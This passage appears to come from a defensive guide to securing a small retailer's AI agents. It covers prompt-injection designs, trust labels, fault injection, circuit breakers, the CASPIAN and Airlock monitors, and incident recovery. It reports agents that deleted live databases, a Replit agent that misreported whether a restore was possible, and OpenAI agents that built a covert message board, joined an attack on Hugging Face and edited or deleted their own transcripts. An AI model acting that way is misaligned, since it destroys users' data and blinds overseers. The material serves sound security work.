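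Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo, and found that FIDES could complete a broad range of its tasks with security guarantees. Getting answers from the isolated model requires extra calls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as a way to "deterministically prevent" indirect prompt injection, which slightly overstates what it does. Only the policy check is deterministic, so an email can still fool the model and influence any action that the policy allows for untrusted data.

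### Six patterns for building an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent that are simpler than using a special interpreter or a labelled conversation, and so may suit a small company better. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

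| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | A message leads to "send order status" or "open a ticket" |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | "Read the new email, then file a ticket" can't turn into a refund |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, which another step combines | One model per complaint returns a category, and a program counts them |
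| Two models | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | Staff get summaries of customers' emails |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Staff request an invoice for a customer |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose | A question becomes a database search, and the agent answers from the results alone |

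The map-reduce pattern would let the shop notice that twelve customers have the same problem without any agent reading all twelve complaints, so one malicious complaint could distort only its own category. Planning first is weaker than it looks because it protects the choice of tools but not their inputs. The agent would still file a ticket, but an attacker could influence the ticket's contents.

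The paper works through ten example applications but doesn't measure success rates or costs. The patterns that call several models will cost more, while an action selector can be cheaper than an ordinary agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. The retailer has partly done this by buying separate agents for support and coding.

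### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a rule that a team can apply in an afternoon. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If the job needs all three properties, the agent should have supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers changes such as deleting a record.

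The support agent has all three properties, just as it met all three conditions of the trifecta. The retailer could remove the first property by letting the agent see only fixed fields, or the third by having staff send its replies. The retailer could also split the work into two sessions, with a conversion between them. A new session doesn't help if the agent reads its notes from the old one.

Two properties can still be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can edit the shop's public website might announce that the shop has closed, without touching any private data. Willison raised this objection soon after Meta published the rule. Meta presented the rule as a way to reduce risk and offered no benchmark or guarantee. The rule works best as a quick way to find the agents that need one of the stronger designs.

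### After 2025

Jing and colleagues list AgentVisor and Parallax, both from 2026, among the systems that separate an agent's decisions from its power to act. The products that Anthropic describes instead rely on two predictive filters, one on incoming text and one on outgoing actions. Anthropic expects the two to fail independently because they examine different things, though nothing guarantees it. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft combines firmer standing instructions, markers around untrusted text and a detection service, and has also developed FIDES.

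Filters are easier to add to an existing product because nobody has to label its data or write a policy for each tool. They also suit open-ended work such as browsing, where a strict policy might block half of what users want. The shop can use both, with a filter to reduce bad requests and a label check on the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

Most published results concern models without surrounding software, or small benchmarks. A new public contest may help fill this gap because it targets agents together with the software that companies run around them. Several AI developers are sponsoring the three-week bounty, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the largest and most realistic test of its kind so far.

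### What labels can't catch

Labels record where data came from, but not whether it is true. Suppose a courier files 300 false complaints about a competitor, and a manager asks the agent which courier causes the most complaints. Every design above would let the agent answer, because answering a manager counts as harmless. The manager then cancels the competitor's contract, so the false data causes damage even though no tool call broke the policy. Showing the manager how many complaints match a real order would help more than a stricter label.

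The retailer also has to write the policies, and with 15 tools, two levels of trust and four groups of readers, it has 120 combinations to consider. It can block most of them by default, but each block that interferes with real work leads to a request for an exception. The people who grant exceptions are often busy and may not know what else the tool can do, and a policy that is too loose looks the same as a good one until an attack succeeds.

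Approval by staff has a similar weakness. If the shop gets 60 refund requests a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, an employee who checks them all will see a fraudulent one about once a month, after approving nearly 2,000 honest ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the automatic rule for double charges settles nine in ten requests, staff have only six a day to check. Fraudulent requests fail the rule, so they all go to staff, and about one in 200 of the requests staff check is then fraudulent.

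An employee who reads only the agent's explanation may approve what the attacker wanted. In the Gray Swan competition, successful attacks usually left no trace in the agent's final reply. The conventional program should therefore fill in the approval screen, showing the amount, the destination and the source of each.

The hardest limitation is that most ordinary software doesn't carry labels. The support agent may write a correctly labelled ticket to a database that has no column for labels. At night, another program copies the tickets into a spreadsheet for the finance team. Weeks later an agent opens the spreadsheet, which contains O'Brien's words, or a thief's, without a label, and treats them as trusted because the file comes from the retailer's own finance department.

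Files and code can also lose their labels. In the Cline attack, a label on the issue-sorting agent's messages would have helped only if the cache had stored it with the altered files and the release workflow had checked it. People can also remove labels. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a request to CaMeL, the privileged model reads the email as part of the trusted request, before any of the protections apply.

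The retailer can add a label column to its own ticket database, but not to every program it buys. A safer default is to treat unlabeled data as untrusted, and to work out trust from the map of who can write to each source rather than from the file's name. This will restrict agents more often. For example, the finance spreadsheet would need its own approved conversion before an agent could pay an invoice from it.

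## Testing the barriers, stopping a cascade and recovering

A barrier in the design may be missing from the running system. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, trying to load a web page from inside the environment would have revealed the open connection. The retailer should therefore try to get through its own barriers. It can start in a test copy of the shop with invented customers, and repeat the tests whenever someone adds a tool or a permission.

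### Planting marked text

The codewords used to measure how far text spreads can also test barriers. Each untrusted source gets its own codeword. In the shop, these sources include customers' emails, the courier's messages and any website the agents read. A tester puts each codeword into an ordinary message, waits until the slowest nightly job has run, and then searches every prompt, data store, log and outgoing email for the codewords. The tester waits because a program may copy tickets into a finance spreadsheet only at night.

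The tester then compares the results with the map:

| Planted in an email | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A codeword | It stays in the support agent's prompts, the ticket database, the support notes and replies to the sender | It appears in anything the coding agent reads or writes |
| A false claim that the payment form rejects valid cards | The retailer's own card test runs and finds nothing wrong | The coding agent changes the card check |
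| A request for a £4,000 refund to a different card | The request waits for staff | The payments service pays |

If an ordinary program enforces the barrier, one failure is enough to fail the test. The tester has to repeat the attempt many times if the barrier depends on a model, and even 100 attempts without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

A search for the codeword misses agents that act on a claim without repeating it. Xie and colleagues therefore also count an agent as having adopted a claim if its conclusion would not hold without it, and they exclude outputs that mention the claim only to reject it. The shop can approximate this by running the same case with and without the planted claim and comparing what the agents do.

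A test of how well one agent checks another's work shouldn't give the checker the right answer. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a model that directed work between agents recovered from 83% of hidden errors, but the researchers had given it the correct value from the previous step and attribute most of its success to that.

### Breaking components on purpose

The next tests disable or slow one component at a time. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it to live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix. Existing tools can produce many of these faults. For example, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions NetEm, which can delay, lose, duplicate or corrupt network traffic.

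*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) provides a useful checklist for an agent's tools: a timeout, an unavailable tool, malformed output, a changed data format, a partial response, outdated information and contradictory evidence. It separately tests wrong but plausible answers, which produce no error message. In the shop, some of these tests would look like this:

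| Fault | Pass |
| --- | --- |
| The ticket database doesn't answer | The support agent stops after the permitted number of attempts, and emails wait |
| The pipeline takes an hour per build | No change has more than one build in the queue |
| The scanner for injected instructions is off | The support agent stops reading new mail |
| A coding note contains a plausible falsehood | The resulting change waits for staff review |
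| The payments service makes a refund but its confirmation gets lost | The customer receives one refund |

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a version of the last fault by crashing an agent's program around the moment its action took effect, then replaying the request. The simpler versions of the program repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The full version never did, because it kept a durable record of each action and the receiving system recognised repeated requests. When Xu disabled the step that checks the receiving system after a crash, the program still didn't repeat any actions, but in all 100 trials where the action had already happened, it couldn't determine whether it had. The receiving system was a small test database, so the exact rates may not carry over to a payments service.

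Revoking a credential needs its own test. A small program uses the credential for a harmless request every second, at every service that accepts it, while a colleague revokes it. The test measures how long it takes until the last service rejects the credential. Some services store the result of a credential check and don't check again for a while. If the repository checks every 15 minutes, an agent that acts every 5 seconds could take up to 180 more actions. The shop might require every service to reject a revoked credential within a minute. This test would have helped Cline's maintainers, because the attacker's credential still worked after they had replaced credentials.

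Testing components one at a time is not enough, because each can behave correctly and still spread a failure. The support agent passes its test if it summarises complaints accurately, and the coding agent passes if it does what tickets ask, yet together they turn a stranger's request into code. Faults can also combine, as the reduced capacity, extra traffic and hidden defect did in the Microsoft outage.

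The divided shop has seven components, which form 21 pairs. If each component can be either slow or off, there are 14 tests of single components and 84 tests of pairs. A program could feasibly run them all, but a small company could start with pairs that exchange data or depend on the same supplier. It should then rehearse a whole incident, in which staff halt agents and restore data while the pipeline is slow.

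### Watching four channels together

Tests can't cover every failure, so the retailer also needs to detect failures in progress. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks messages, shared memory, tool calls and code execution together. For each pair of agents in each of these channels, the monitor estimates how much one agent's activity improves predictions of what the other does next, compared with using only the other's own history. It combines these estimates into a matrix and calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence.

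A large λ₁ alone doesn't trigger an alarm, because a busy but healthy team can have one. CASPIAN issues a first warning only when λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂ both grow and the relative gap g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁ shrinks. For example, if λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the warning starts. CASPIAN can confirm the warning immediately if a path between agents is strong enough and the influence has either spread across channels or abruptly changed in structure. Otherwise, it monitors the team for 1/g turns (four in this example) and confirms the warning only if it persists for at least half of them.

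The researchers tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, of which 558 were attacks and 169 were harmless. They ran each scenario in four frameworks for building teams of agents, which produced 2,908 records. With the alarm set so that 5% of harmless runs triggered it, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks, and 74% within five turns of the attack entering the system. With messages as the only channel, both figures fell to 61%.

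It also did better than other monitors on AutoGen, one of the four frameworks:

| Monitor | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Detected within five turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for single messages | 28% | 20% |
| A model that reads the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the pattern of messages | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

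The paper reports inconsistent detection rates for CASPIAN on another framework, LLM Debate. The rate is 84% in the comparison with other monitors but ranges from 72% to 76% in the main results. Venkatesh and colleagues also didn't test attackers who knew about the monitor and tried to avoid it.

Watching only messages would be useless in the shop, because its two agents exchange everything through stored data. CASPIAN also models influence between agents, so the retailer would still need ordinary monitoring of queues, errors and failed payments to notice trouble between the pipeline and the payments service.

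A 5% false alarm rate is high for a system that is rarely attacked. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, every 1,000 runs will produce an average of about 50 false alarms and 0.79 real ones, so about one alarm in 64 will be real. That is accurate enough to justify delaying a deployment or calling someone to look, but halting the whole shop at each alarm would do more harm than most attacks.

### Breakers and the clock

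A circuit breaker is an automatic switch that cuts a connection or halts a component when errors or activity pass a limit. Its main advantage over a person is speed. If someone takes 10 minutes to look at an alert, an agent that acts every 5 seconds will have taken 120 actions by then. A breaker that trips after 10 unusual writes, such as changes to files the agent has never touched before, would stop the same agent within a minute if every action were such a write.

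| Share of actions that are unusual writes | Actions before the breaker trips | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 | 50 seconds |
| One in four | 40 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| One in twelve | 120 | 10 minutes |
| None | No limit | Never trips |

When only one action in twelve looks unusual, the breaker is no faster than the person. The breaker also needs to count unusual actions across all copies of an agent. Otherwise ten copies could each make nine unusual writes, 90 in total, without tripping a breaker.

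Counting doesn't help when one action does all the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says this took nine seconds and a single request. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer requested them through its website, but not when a program requested them directly. Railway has since applied the delay to both, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers now have two days to notice and undo a deletion, which probably protects their data better than any alarm would.

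Spending and rate limits cap the damage even if nobody detects a problem. If automatic refunds are limited to £50 each and 20 a day, they can cost at most £1,000 a day. The payments service should enforce these limits, because an agent that fails to follow its instructions could also exceed a limit written in them.

Staged release limits the damage from bad code by releasing it to a few customers first. Suppose the retailer takes 600 payments an hour and a change wrongly rejects one card in five. If the change goes to 1% of customers for half an hour, only three payments use it, and there is a 51% chance that all three succeed. With 10% of customers, 30 payments use it, and the chance of at least one wrong rejection is about 99.9%. A very small first stage exposes few customers to a fault but may not reveal it, so the retailer has to wait longer or move to a larger stage before trusting the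 result.

The usual response to overload is load shedding, which means rejecting some requests so that the rest succeed. The shop's pipeline could refuse the coding agent's new builds once two hours of work are waiting, while still accepting urgent repairs from staff. The refusal should include a time to try again, or the agent may retry at once.

### When the breaker causes the outage

A breaker that trips wrongly is a component failure, and other components may depend on what it stopped. If a shop's orders must pass through ten breakers, and each trips wrongly once every 100 days, the shop will have one false stoppage every ten days on average.

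Breakers are also likely to trip wrongly at bad times. After a faulty update, hundreds of customers may complain within an hour. The support agent then writes far more tickets than usual, and a breaker that treats this as an attack halts the agent just when customers need it. An attacker who knows the breaker's limit can also trip it on purpose.

Logging can have a similar effect. Xu's full program did not mark an action as finished unless it had saved evidence of it. When he made saving fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The full program handled about one-seventh as much work as the version without safeguards. The retailer might accept that for refunds and deployments but not for looking up an order.

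A breaker can do less harm if it restricts an agent instead of stopping it. For example, the support agent could keep reading mail and drafting replies while its tickets wait for approval. The rule for reconnecting should depend on the fault. After an overload, a breaker can let one request through and reconnect if it succeeds. This test doesn't show that reconnecting is safe after suspected contamination, because a working connection can still carry malicious instructions.

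*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related distinction between transient halts, which can go to an automatic recovery process, and persistent ones, which can't. In its design, the agent system isn't allowed to change the baseline used to judge its behaviour, so it can't clear a persistent halt by redefining what is normal.

### Choosing what to stop

The map can limit how much a breaker has to stop. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives an example with 17 agents. When one fails, the breaker blocks six others that depend on it directly or indirectly, and the remaining ten keep working. But blocking everything downstream can still stop agents that never read the faulty output.

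*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to stop only what bad data has reached. The system records what each agent reads and writes. When an alert flags a faulty output, the system uses this record to trace where the output went and blocks the affected agents or their actions. In one test, a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a wrong entry, and the assistant used the schedule to control a lamp. A separate agent ran other devices without reading the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work.

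| What the operator stopped | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Commands from the unaffected agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| The faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| All device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Only what the schedule had reached | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule did nothing because the assistant had already read it. A comparison of Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's system for connecting agents, showed the same pattern. Cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent did so in all 42 but lost all the unaffected work that was at risk. Airlock also succeeded in all 42, and its simpler setting kept a median of 83% of that work.

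These tests gave Airlock a correct alert, which a real operator may not have. When CASPIAN detected a successful attack, it identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework. In the other cases, a trace that relied on CASPIAN would have started in the wrong place.

The speed of containment also matters. In the main tests, Airlock typically took 0.18 seconds to confirm that it had contained a fault. When Zhan and colleagues simulated 63 sites on two machines, Airlock's central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm after the alert.

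### The order of recovery

Once a cascade is under way, the shop's staff should work in this order:

1. Halt the agents and freeze deployments.
2. Revoke the credentials that the agents held or could read.
3. Copy the logs, prompts and memory stores to a place the agents can't reach.
4. Find the contaminated memory, tickets, files and code.
5. Restore clean versions from copies the agents couldn't alter.
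6. Readmit work slowly.

Halting the agents comes first because it takes seconds and stops them from doing new damage. If an attacker has a stolen password, a second person should revoke it at the same time, since halting the agents won't stop the attacker. The halt must include any agent trying to repair the fault. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied such agents, warning that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it.

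A halt can interrupt an agent just after it has acted, so staff have to compare its record of unfinished actions with the systems it was using. If the record shows a refund in progress, they should check in the payments service whether it went through before anyone tries again.

Staff have to copy the evidence before cleaning up, because deleting a false note also deletes the best clue to where it came from. To find the other bad items, they start from the earliest known one and trace everything that read it. As with trust labels, the safest rule is to suspect whatever an agent wrote after reading a bad item. Airlock uses the same rule unless an agent declares which inputs it used. This produces a long list, but staff can remove unaffected items later.

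Restarting an agent empties its prompt but leaves its stored data unchanged. Suppose the coding agent weakened the card check because of a false note. If staff restore the code and restart the agent, it reads the note again on its next job and makes the same change. In the *AgentWorm* experiment, the planted instruction survived every restart for this reason. After a late alert in Airlock's lamp test, the assistant no longer sent wrong lamp commands, but it gave no correct answers about the schedule because the error was already in its memory.

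Staff should keep every agent that can write to the stores halted until all the stores are clean. Otherwise an agent can copy the false note from a store that still contains it into one that staff have just cleaned. Staff also need a backup from before the contamination. If the note dates from Monday, Tuesday's backup contains it, so they have to restore Sunday's. That loses two days of real tickets, which they then have to rebuild from customers' emails.

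Cleaning up after a cascade isn't enough if the route it used stays open. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they had used their legitimate credentials to turn a shared software package store into a message board. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but newly started agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

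Before reconnecting the shop's agents, staff should repeat the codeword test. They can then restore read access first, write access later and deployment last. After a two-day halt, 100 complaints might be waiting. If each needs a build, sending them all to the coding agent at once would give the pipeline more than eight hours of work and could start another metastable failure. Releasing eight an hour would take about half a day. Together with the two new complaints that arrive each hour, this makes ten builds an hour, which is below the pipeline's limit of 12.

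### A deleted database

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data engineering courses. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev published a detailed timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

He managed the site's servers with Terraform, a conventional program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists the resources it manages. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left this file on the old one. The failure then developed as follows:

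| Step | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| Terraform finds no state file, assumes nothing exists and starts creating duplicates | Conventional |
| Grigorev notices, stops it and asks Claude Code, a coding agent, to remove the duplicates | Human decision |
| He copies the old state file to the new laptop, and the agent puts it in place of the current one | AI |
| The agent decides that Terraform's "destroy" command would be a cleaner way to finish | AI |
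| Terraform deletes everything in the old file, including the live database and its automatic backups | Conventional |

The agent had valid credentials, and Terraform executed the command correctly. Grigorev took responsibility, saying he had relied too much on the agent and his backups. Claude had earlier advised him to keep his new project separate from the course site, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

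The deletion happened at about 11 pm. Grigorev could see a record of the previous night's backup, but couldn't open it. Around midnight he paid for faster support from Amazon, his cloud provider. By about 12.30 am, Amazon had found a copy that wasn't visible to him. It restored the copy about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

The recovery depended on a copy that Grigorev didn't know existed and that his credentials, and therefore his agent, couldn't delete. PocketOS was lucky in the same way. Its backups disappeared with the database, and the newest backup it could still restore was three months old. Its customers started rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters.

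An agent is a poor source of advice on whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and told the user that restoring the old version wouldn't work. According to Fortune (2025), the user recovered the data anyway.

Grigorev has since stored backups outside Terraform's control and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can count the rows in one table. This shows that the backup can be restored, but it wouldn't detect false data, so the shop should check a few known orders in the restored database. It should also confirm that the coding agent's credential can't delete the backups.

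### The people and the logs

Grigorev had to arrange support while the site was down. A company can decide beforehand who joins the call. The shop needs someone who can halt the agents, someone who can revoke credentials, and the people who run the database, pipeline and payments service. It also needs someone who can authorize closing the checkout, and contacts at the cloud and model providers. In a small company, one person may have several of these jobs. One person should also lead the response and keep track of what everyone has changed.

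The teams should meet before anyone is sure which of them is responsible for fixing the problem. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

To find a cause across AI and non-AI components, the group needs logs that connect them:

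| What to record | Why |
| --- | --- |
| A request number that passes from email to ticket, code change and deployment | It links records in different systems |
| The exact text each model received, including tool descriptions and web pages | The originals may have changed since |
| Every tool call, its result and the credential it used | They show what the agent did and with whose authority |
| The model version, standing instructions and running copy of the agent | Two copies may behave differently |
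| The author and sources of each stored item | Staff can follow a false note back to its origin |
| Changes to software, settings and permissions | The cause may be an ordinary update |
| Queue lengths, errors and retries | They help to distinguish overload from contamination |

If the payments service starts rejecting valid cards, staff can trace the fault from the deployment back to the code change, the coding agent's run, the ticket it read, the support agent's run and the original email. If the ticket database records only "support agent" as the author, they can't trace it past the ticket. Timestamps alone can't replace the request number, because if two machines' clocks differ by ten seconds and an agent acts every five, the logs may show an effect before its cause.

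Tests need to be labelled in the same logs that investigators use to trace real failures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a message, tool call or model reply and marks the delay in the record of that step. Without such a mark, an investigator might mistake an earlier test for the start of a real failure.

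The agents must not be able to edit these records. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. The program that runs an agent should immediately send each record to a separate store, using a credential that can add entries but not change or remove them. That store will contain customers' messages and perhaps passwords, so the retailer should restrict read access and delete old records on a schedule. It should pause these deletions during an investigation, or the email that started the cascade may disappear before anyone finds it.
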